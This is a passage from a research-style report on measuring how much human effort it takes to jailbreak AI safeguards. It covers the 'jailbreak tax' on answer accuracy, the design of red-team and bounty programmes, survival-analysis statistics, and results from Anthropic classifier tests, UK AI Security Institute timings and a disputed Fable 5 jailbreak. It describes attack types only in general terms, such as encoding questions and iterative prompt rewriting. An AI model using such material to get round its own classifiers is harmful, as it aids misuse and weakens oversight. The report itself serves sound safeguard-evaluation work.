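These results favour breaking the judgement into parts, as rubrics also do. JADES's developers created the first set, so JADES's lead on the second set, which a rival judge's developers created, is better evidence. Mu counted partial successes as successes, and the ranking might change under a stricter standard. The comparison did not include Anthropic's or FAR.AI's grading. FAR.AI's judges agreed with people on 89.0% of their own sample, but this figure isn't comparable with Mu's because the two studies graded different answers.

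### Does evasion make the answers worse?

A model can comply fully with a request and still give a wrong answer. The prompts that get past safeguards are often long or strangely written, which can make it harder for the model to work out the answer. FAR.AI's grading would largely miss such errors, because neither the judges nor the human labellers checked whether answers were accurate.

Checking harmful answers takes rare expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They define the jailbreak tax as

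tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Leaving refusals out of J separates the quality of the answers from how often the attack works.

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one test on school mathematics, an iterative attack that rewrites the prompt had a tax of 91%, which would reduce the original model's accuracy from 94% to about 8%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. If every non-refusal were counted as a success, the resulting curve would therefore not distinguish very good answers from nearly useless ones.

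Anthropic also found large losses in accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had got past their older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy less.

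Later work supports that concern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it.

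Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues used only attacks that apply a fixed template or code and did not retest the iterative rewriting attacks that caused the heaviest losses in the earlier study. They also tested newer and much more capable models.

The average loss is a poor guide to the attacks that matter most, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Among those that do, some complicated codes reduce the model's accuracy by about a third. But one automated iterative attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers and reduced accuracy on the harmless test questions by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to weaken their models.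 That advice is sound, but Timm and colleagues overstate the study's findings when they cite it as showing that this loss disappears as models improve.

Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly need recall. In a preliminary test, an unsafeguarded version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This may be because small mistakes build up over many steps, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. If attackers want a model to do a whole job, testers will need to grade the finished work, because scores on single answers could make a jailbreak look more useful than it is.

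## How is the effort of human attackers measured?

Grading determines when an attacker's curve steps up, and the time the person worked determines where that step falls on the horizontal axis. Testers can get very different figures for the same safeguards by hiring different people or counting their hours differently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

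Clymer and colleagues propose a detailed protocol for a hypothetical developer. Anthropic's bounty programmes share several of the protocol's features and show how those features work in practice.

### Choosing and equipping the attackers

The hypothetical developer hires contractors with technical skill and credentials in evading safeguards, and runs a public competition, or bug bounty, that pays outsiders for successful attacks. A mixed group should try a wider range of methods than a few specialists would.

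Clymer and colleagues are worried about novices, but they hire specialists as testers because they would rather underestimate the effort an attacker needs than overestimate it. If the testers are less able than real attackers, the developer will overestimate that effort and may release a dangerous system. With more able testers, the developer will underestimate it and may restrict a system that was safe enough. Clymer and colleagues prefer this second error, though they warn that very cautious evaluations can amount to crying wolf.

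For the same reason, testers should have all the resources and information a novice could get, including other AI models, research papers, paid crowd workers and a cash budget. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at release, testers should see it beforehand. Otherwise they will spend hours discovering what real attackers could read. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to the participants in their test.

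Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent than novices on average. But a public system may have thousands of novice users, and ten testers who easily beat the average novice can still be less able than the best of those users.

Recruitment also narrows the group. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, mostly based on written answers that a language model scored for effort, skill and ethics. Most had attacked language models before. Only an estimated 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Counting all 405 would have more than doubled the apparent number of attackers.

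The testers also need a realistic target. In Clymer and colleagues' protocol, testers attack a close copy of the safeguards that the developer will deploy, and the copy may lack the real system's faults. Sharma and colleagues received one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but they traced its success to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. They didn't count it as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. A real attacker would still have benefited from the error, so a cost curve for a whole deployed system should include such successes.

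### Pay, instructions and motives

The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their attacks reveal. Competition participants earn money only for fulfilled requests. Both groups are supposed to get as many requests fulfilled as quickly as they can while avoiding account bans, as a real attacker would.

Clymer and colleagues advise against using testers who own shares in the developer. Such testers gain if the company releases the model, and a slow, unsuccessful search for attacks makes release more likely. Employees may also hesitate to delay a colleague's launch. Either motive can bias the measurement without dishonesty, because a tester only has to stop a little early or leave a promising idea untried.

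A bounty's reward structure can favour one part of the curve over another. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced those for attacks that answered fewer questions. These changes make sense if the aim is to find universal jailbreaks, but they give participants less reason to report an early, partial success, so the results may overstate the time needed to get the first one or two answers.

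The instructions given to testers may also affect the results. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions, and gave each version to the same automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successes, while those that explicitly defined harm were associated with fewer. No people took part in the study, and five original texts are too few to separate the effect of an example from that of the rest of the text. Still, Feffer and colleagues' advice to publish the instructions alongside the results has little downside unless the instructions would help an attacker.

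Boredom is harder to prevent. Clymer and colleagues want some testers to keep searching for months, and a long flat stretch on a curve could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the tester has stopped trying. Even short sessions can be tiring. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 45-minute sessions in which 20 people tried to get stereotyped output from a model. Although 52 of their 82 attacks succeeded, they rated effort highest of the demands on them, at an average of 8.4 compared with 4.05 for physical demand, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. The subject matter may have added to the strain, but people who fail for weeks have even more reason to lose interest.

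To keep contractors motivated, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe drops those who do much worse than their peers. This may work, but it also removes people whose unusual approach might have succeeded later.

### Logging the hours

The measured time should include all the time a tester spends trying to get past the safeguards. Time away from the keyboard, such as reading about published jailbreaks or planning an attack, should count because a real attacker would have to spend it too.

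Measured effort depends on whether planning time is counted, so testers who leave it out should say so. In the privacy test reported in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), testers attacked an anonymised set of search data and scored 93 hits. They spent about 185 hours on testing and another 98 on strategy and planning, which works out to 3.0 hours per hit with planning and 2.0 hours without it.

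The simplest way to measure the hours attackers spend is to ask them. Cunningham and colleagues had participants report how long they had spent developing each attack they submitted. Participants can report work that the developer's computers don't record, but they may misremember it. Because they report hours only for the attacks they submit, time spent on abandoned ideas can easily be left out.

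Sharma and colleagues combined reports with usage logs. They estimated each participant's hours by dividing time into equal intervals and adding up the intervals in which the participant made at least one query.

The length of the interval greatly affects the measured time. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:02, 10:20 and 11:40. With five-minute intervals, three contain queries, so the tester is credited with 15 minutes. With half-hour intervals, two contain queries, so the tester is credited with an hour. Neither figure shows what the tester was doing between 10:20 and 11:40.

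To choose the interval length, Sharma and colleagues surveyed participants during the programme and received 69 usable reports of hours worked. They picked the interval that brought the log-based total closest to the reported total. Each respondent received $50 and was told that the payment didn't depend on the hours reported. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may still have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate for everyone. Their 90% confidence interval for the whole programme is 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method with five-minute intervals for a later system, and that choice could explain part of any difference between the two programmes' totals.

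Logs also include activity that isn't an attack. A participant with free access to a model may use it for ordinary work, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users with a classifier refusal rate above 5%. This filter probably removes a lot of ordinary use, but it could also remove careful attackers who rarely trigger the classifiers, the ones developers most need to know about.

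A programme's total hours can't replace individual curves. If 100 people each work for 30 hours, the total is 3,000 hours, but the results don't show what one person could do in more than 30 hours. To draw a curve, the developer needs to track each tester's hours and record how many they had worked at each success.

### Testing bans separately

If the developer banned testers whenever the safeguards called for it, testers would spend much of their time trying to regain access instead of searching for jailbreaks, and good or bad luck with a few bans could change the results considerably. Regaining access also requires different skills from jailbreaking, and someone who is good at persuading a model to answer may know nothing about getting through identity checks.

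Clymer and colleagues therefore split the measurement into two tests. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds time to their recorded time. Testers still have a reason to avoid bans because the added time lowers their score. In the second test, another red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and obtain a new account. Testers can't use illegal methods, so experts estimate how much those would help. The developer has to run this second test only once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing research instead.

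If a tester has spent h hours attacking and received b bans, and each ban costs c hours, then

adjusted time = h + b × c.

A tester who attacks for 40 hours and receives six bans, each counted as five hours, has an adjusted time of 70 hours. The developer should add each ban's five hours at the point when the ban occurs, not all at the end. If this tester got the first request fulfilled after 12 hours of attacking and two bans, the curve should take its first step at 22 hours.

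The formula assumes that every ban takes the same time to recover from, so its total may be too high or too low. If an attacker needs ten hours to find a way to open the first new account and two hours for each later one, recovering from six bans would take 20 hours, for a total of 60. If the identity checks became stricter each time, so that recovering from the first ban took five hours and each later recovery took five hours more than the last, six bans would add 105 hours, for a total of 145. The second red team should therefore try to regain access repeatedly.

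Separate testing also misses ways the two safeguards affect each other. An attacker who expects a ban may practise on another model first, or send fewer and more cautious queries. The time penalty encourages testers to do the same, but only if it is about the right size. Some consequences can't be measured in hours. For example, a person who fears being reported to the police may give up after the first warning.

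Despite these problems, leaving bans out would be worse. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, argues that red teaming needs to cover whole deployed systems, partly because they can detect and ban malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends testing components separately and combining the results, since testing everything at once is often impractical.

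### Testing patches

Patching causes a different problem because testers work through requests much faster than real attackers would. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may have time to use only a few answers before the developer's daily update, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of the harmful project. By the time they need more answers, the update may have blocked the jailbreak. A tester has no such project and could get through the entire request set before the update.

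The solution is to update the safeguards every 24 hours or after a tester gets a certain number of requests fulfilled, whichever comes first. That number is the most requests a real attacker could benefit from in a day. Clymer and colleagues use three requests in their example.

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours and needs one more hour to use it on all 30 requests in a set. With daily updates alone, the tester could finish after 21 hours. Now suppose the safeguards update after every three successes, and the tester needs four hours after each update to find a version of the jailbreak that works. The tester has to do this nine times, so the total is 20 + 9 × 4 + 1 = 57 hours.

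Most of the measured effort now comes from the rule about updates. The assumption behind that rule is doubtful, because an attacker could use a working jailbreak to collect all 30 answers on the first day and save them. That would be difficult if later questions depended on the results of earlier work, but easy if the attacker knew all the questions from the start, in which case 21 hours is the better estimate. A developer could publish the curve with and without this assumption to show how much it changes the result.

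The test may also make patching look more effective than it is, because testers submit their successful jailbreaks to the developer and real attackers won't. Patches in the test should use only information the developer would have in deployment.

If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer learns little about how well patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak that testers do find to make several variants, and giving each variant to a different tester. The developer can then use one discovery to measure how long several people take to find a working jailbreak again after a patch. These results aren't fully independent because the variants all come from the same jailbreak, and a patch that works well against them may do little against a new kind of attack.

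### Combining the curves

Once each tester's curve includes the time for bans and patches, the developer has to combine the curves into an estimate for attackers in general. Clymer and colleagues express this estimate as a probability distribution over the number of requests fulfilled after any given time. They don't prescribe a statistical method for producing it, and simple summaries of the curves can be misleading.

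The median time is how long a typical tester needed. The mean helps estimate the total time many attackers would spend, but a few very slow testers can raise it a lot. The fastest time matters most if one successful attacker can share the jailbreak with everyone else.

That fastest time depends heavily on how many people took part. If every tester has the same constant chance of success per hour and would take 100 hours on average, the fastest of ten will take 10 hours on average and the fastest of a hundred will take one hour. In practice, everyone needs some time to learn the system, so the figure wouldn't fall so far. But a small test will still tend to produce a longer fastest time than a large one against the same safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues chose successes per thousand queries as their main measure for this reason. The fastest time against their final system was 30 hours,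 the longest of the four systems they tested, but that system also received the fewest queries.

The average of several testers' curves may not describe any individual tester. If one tester finds a universal jailbreak and gets ten requests fulfilled while another gets none, the average is five, although neither tester was ever close to five. This is a good reason to keep the full distribution and publish the individual curves.

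### People who never succeed

Many testers will stop before they reach a given number of requests, so their results are censored. Leaving these testers out makes the safeguards look easier to evade, because only the people who succeeded remain. Cunningham and colleagues' mean discovery times have this limitation because they cover only successful attacks.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before some patients have had the event being studied, and they handle it with survival analysis. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied survival analysis to automated attacks in *Helpful to a Fault*, counting the strategies tried before the first success. It also works with hours of human effort.

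In an invented example, six testers each try to get five requests fulfilled. Three succeed, after 6, 10 and 20 hours. One gives up after 12 hours, and the other two are still trying when the test ends at 40 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of testers who would not yet have succeeded at each point. Let dᵢ be the number who succeed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ the number still trying just before it. Then

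S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all success times tᵢ up to t.

| Hour | Still trying | Successes | Estimated share without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The tester who gave up after 12 hours counts as still trying at 6 and 10 hours but not at 20. The calculation uses those 12 hours without success and doesn't assume when the tester would have succeeded.

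The estimated median is 20 hours, the first time at which the estimated share of testers who have not yet succeeded falls to half or less. Dropping the three unsuccessful testers would be wrong, and would give a median of 10 hours and a mean of 12. Treating their stopping times as successes would also be wrong, and would give a median of 16 hours.

An ordinary mean is impossible to calculate here, because nobody knows how long the last two testers would have needed. Statisticians can use a restricted mean instead, the average time without success within the length of the test. It equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve:

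6 × 1 + 4 × 0.833 + 10 × 0.667 + 20 × 0.444 ≈ 24.9 hours.

Talokar and colleagues use the area on the other side of the curve, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. In this example, it would be 40 − 24.9 = 15.1 hours. A larger value means that attackers succeed earlier. Such a measure can distinguish between two systems that the same number of attackers eventually break, if they break one much sooner. But researchers can compare these values only if they used the same cut-off time.

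Talokar and colleagues also use the Cox regression model to estimate how the language of an attack changes the chance of success at each step, adjusting for the difficulty of the harmful tasks. A developer with enough human testers could use the same method to compare experienced and inexperienced attackers.

Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that people who stop early had the same prospects as those who carried on. This is doubtful in red teaming. Someone who quits out of frustration was probably making less progress than the others, and someone whom the developer dropped for poor results almost certainly was. Such departures make the safeguards look weaker than they were for the original group. If the best testers leave for better-paid work, the safeguards will look stronger than they were.

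A developer can check how much this matters by trying extreme assumptions. If the tester who left after 12 hours would never have succeeded, 50% of testers would have succeeded within 40 hours. If that tester would have succeeded immediately after leaving, the figure would be 67%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 56%. With only six testers, chance creates more uncertainty than the gap between the two extremes, so the developer should also give a confidence interval.

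### Beyond the end of the test

Some attackers will search for longer than any tester did, so Clymer and colleagues extend the combined curve into a smooth trend. The shape of past results is a poor guide to what comes next. A curve that has stayed at zero for 40 hours could stay there for another 400, or it could jump to the top in the next hour because somebody finds a universal jailbreak. The most cautious approach is to assume that the jump happens the moment the test ends. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious extrapolation for developers who test only at intervals, but they would prefer continuous testing because extrapolation is so difficult.

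In continuous testing, the red team keeps working after release, and its curve changes as new methods appear online. In one example, the developer has to fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month of a forecast that risk will become too high. A single test before release can't provide that warning, but it is easier to control because the developer can give everyone the same system, instructions and number of hours. It is also the only kind of test that can prevent a dangerous release.

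A bounty programme is a practical way to continue testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have supported bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But bounties are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring effort. Participants come and go, and those who fail may never report their hours. A month without submissions could mean that the safeguards held or that nobody tried hard. To tell the difference, the developer has to record how many people were active and for how long.

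Programme rules that real attackers don't face can also keep capable people away. AI Frontiers reports that researchers who want to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work for grading against a rubric they can't see. They also need permission to discuss their findings publicly.

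Cunningham and colleagues report a bounty in which no participant found a jailbreak that got one of their systems to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unsafeguarded model would. Expert red team members outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The participants' failure was therefore a censored result for those people with those tools.

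The skill of the attackers also changes over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says that the institute's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever defences improved. An hour of expert work may therefore achieve more than it did a year earlier, so a new system that takes as long to break as its predecessor did may still have considerably stronger safeguards. One way to check is to have the current red team attack the old system as well, preferably using people who have never worked on it.

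## What have tests with human attackers found?

### Anthropic's first two tests

In January 2025, Anthropic published its first large test with human attackers, who tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by an early version of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports, and Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unsafeguarded one to count.

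Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that conclusion depends on their strict definition of "universal". Under the "majority" definition that Cunningham and colleagues used a year later, all nine reports that answered more than six questions in half detail would have counted as universal jailbreaks.

The programme lasted two months, according to Anthropic, but the average active participant worked for only about 26 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate per hour of work, finding none in 4,720 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above one per 1,575 hours. It would not rule out a rate of one per 2,000 hours, and a large group of attackers could work that many hours in a few weeks.

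This early system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have offered it as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with fewer safeguards. The success rate was about 16% on a model with no safeguards and 14% on one with refusal training alone. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the model didn't give the answer Anthropic was looking for. Nobody tried to adapt the prompts to the weaker versions, so the percentages don't show how many hours each safeguard adds.

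In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

Only one of the four participants had a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second one borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the attack for some of the others. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. All four would have reached the highest success level on a safeguard evasion cost curve.

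The five quiet days are hard to interpret. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so some capable people may have started late or tried harder after that. The participant count may also understate how many people tried. It matches the number of users who passed the first question, 339, which suggests that Anthropic left out anyone who attempted it and failed.

The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

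The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 could easily be chance. At a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two tests also used different questions and covered different topics, so their results can't be used to determine whether one system was stronger than the other.

### Is the newer design harder to break?

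Cunningham and colleagues published the next large set of results in January 2026, comparing four designs. The old one checks requests and answers separately. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request, which makes it easier to recognise an answer that looks harmless on its own because it is in code. In the third design, a classifier that uses less compute checks traffic first and passes about a tenth of it to a stronger one. The fourth uses a linear probe for the first check, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity.

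The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to the newer design if that design were no better than the old one.

| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Probability if no better than the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
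| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 25% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 15% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the old design had 2.2 times as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the exchange classifier (the published counts give 2.1), and they describe the exchange classifier as substantially more robust. Testers found thirteen such vulnerabilities in the old design and two in the exchange classifier, but the old design also received three times as many queries.

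An exact test takes this into account. Red team members found 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and 75.5% of the queries went to the old one. If the systems were equally weak, each vulnerability would have had a 75.5% chance of turning up in the old system, so about 11 of the 15 should have been there. The probability of 13 or more is

P(X ≥ 13) = 0.163 + 0.071 + 0.015 = 0.249,

where the three terms are the binomial probabilities of exactly 13, 14 and 15. Two equally weak systems would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. By convention, researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

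This doesn't show that the two designs are equally strong, because the counts are too small to measure the size of any improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their vulnerability rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the old design could be anywhere from half as vulnerable as the new one to 19 times as vulnerable. There is also a good technical reason to expect an improvement, since the exchange classifier uses information that the old output classifier lacked.

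Reliably detecting a difference between the two designs would take a much larger test. If the old design's true rate is 2.1 times the new one's, testers would need to find about 46 vulnerabilities in total to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the observed rates, that would take about 1.7 million queries on each system.

Combining the three newer designs gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test gives a probability of about 4.5%. But this calculation pools three different systems after the results are known. It also treats every vulnerability as an independent discovery, although one skilled participant may have submitted several related attacks.

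The evidence that the two-stage system matches the exchange classifier is even weaker. Testers found about 0.88 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries in both, but those rates are based on only five vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about one-sixth to ten. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic built the two-stage system to cut computing costs, so the main safety question was whether it had become easier to break.

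The single vulnerability found in the final system also doesn't show that this system is better than the two-stage one, because a system with the two-stage system's vulnerability rate would produce one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time.

#### Queries and hours

Queries also vary in how much effort they take. Participants sent the final system about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, or nearly two a minute, so some may have used software to send them. Automation can lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even when the safeguards haven't changed, because a script may send a hundred variations where a person would have sent five.

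For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced limited credits with free access. This could have had this effect, because participants who don't have to save credits have less reason to think carefully before each query. But Anthropic also provided sample questions and marking guides, which should have made the search more efficient. We can't tell from the totals which change mattered more.

Discovery times avoid the problem with queries, but there are very few of them. On the old system, the four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to develop, according to the people who found them. On the exchange classifier, the only such jailbreak took 100 hours, and one time isn't enough to estimate the average reliably.

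High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, less than on the exchange classifier, although testers found them at nearly the same rate per query on both systems. A developer who counted only queries would therefore miss the exchange classifier's advantage in hours.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red teamers spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. No jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions at even half detail. The calculation used for the 2025 programme therefore rules out a rate above one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

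The result for the two-stage system is less reassuring, because experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though no bounty participant found one that matched an unsafeguarded model's detail. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether any bounty jailbreak answered all eight questions at half detail. They also don't say how many hours the experts needed, so the experts' success can't be plotted on a cost curve. That success also affects how to interpret the final system's result, because the 1,736 hours come from the same kind of programme that missed the two-stage system's universal jailbreaks.

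### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort directly by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It reports two times for biological misuse, 10 minutes and more than seven hours, and the jailbreaks found worked about equally well.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 42-fold gap. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and search times followed an exponential distribution, a gap at least that large in this direction would occur only about 2% of the time. But the institute chose which pair of systems to show, and a pair chosen to illustrate progress will tend to have a large gap.

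A bigger problem with reading the ratio as a measure of better design is that the 10-minute attack reused a public weakness, while the seven-hour attack was new. If nobody had published the weakness, the first system might also have taken hours to break. Ten minutes is still a fair estimate of how long real attackers would have needed at the time, because they could read the same material, but it leaves out the time it took to find the weakness.

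Progress has also been uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them. A company may add an extra monitoring model for biology and nothing comparable for other subjects, so the institute often found it much easier to get the same system to answer other kinds of harmful request. The time needed to get past a system's biology safeguards therefore doesn't show how well it is protected in other subjects. Even within one category, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

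Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the quickest to break. Users can remove the trained refusals with little effort and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't patch copies that other people are running.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. The institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks that people had submitted to a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker if the model can process a language or code that the model monitoring it can't.

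In 2026, the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on all the harmful cyber requests that OpenAI had provided, including tasks in which the model works through many steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Comparing the six hours with the seven hours for biology doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the two tests used different requests and safeguards, and possibly different numbers of people.

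### Points and slices

None of these results is a complete safeguard evasion cost curve. Most are single points near the top of a curve. Some record how far each participant had got when the test ended, which is more like having one point from each of many curves.

| Test | Published result | Place on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| First Anthropic programme | Most questions each participant answered | A slice at the end of the test |
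| Public challenge | Number of people who passed each of eight levels | A slice at the end of the week |
| Old design and exchange classifier | 27 hours on average for four attackers' jailbreaks, 100 hours for one | Points at eight requests, for successful attacks only |
| Final design | No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours | A lower bound, pooled over many people |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes, over seven hours, six hours | One point per system, near the top |

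Participants had worked for different lengths of time when the tests ended, but the published totals don't show this. Someone with two answers after five hours is counted the same as someone with two answers after 100 hours.

The public challenge came closest to producing actual cost curves, but the published chart shows only how many people passed each question. Anthropic had a fixed list of questions, an immediate grade for each answer and logs of every chat, so it could probably have worked out how many hours each participant spent reaching each level. That would have shown whether the four winners advanced steadily or passed most levels soon after finding one good method.

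The UK institute's times, by contrast, show how long it took an expert to be able to get answers to nearly everything, but not whether the same expert had a few useful answers in the first half hour.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the definition of breaking a safeguard affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

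According to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The statement gives only a combined total, so readers can't tell how long any one expert kept trying.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic denied that its safety systems had been jailbroken. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said the method, which works on nearly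 all language models, got the model to keep talking after a refusal but didn't get past the separate classifiers.

The first part of the reply raises a practical difficulty for testers. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Some of the disputed answers may have come from Opus 4.8. Anyone measuring evasion on such a system has to record which model wrote each answer, or they could mistake a blocked request for a successful evasion.

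The distinction between refusals and classifiers is less convincing as a general defence. A cost curve counts answers, whichever safeguard should have stopped them. Anthropic's list of new classifiers for Fable 5 covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but not explosives or psychological manipulation. Where no classifier covers a subject, the model's refusals are the main safeguard, and getting past them is a real evasion if the answer is harmful enough.

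Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter. The claim came without a fixed set of requests or a record of hours spent, and Anthropic judged the answers itself. An independent tester could have asked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same fixed list of questions and graded Fable 5's answers against Mythos 5's.

#### The suspension

A second report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

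Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code. It therefore considered the jailbreak minor and argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a widely used model. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

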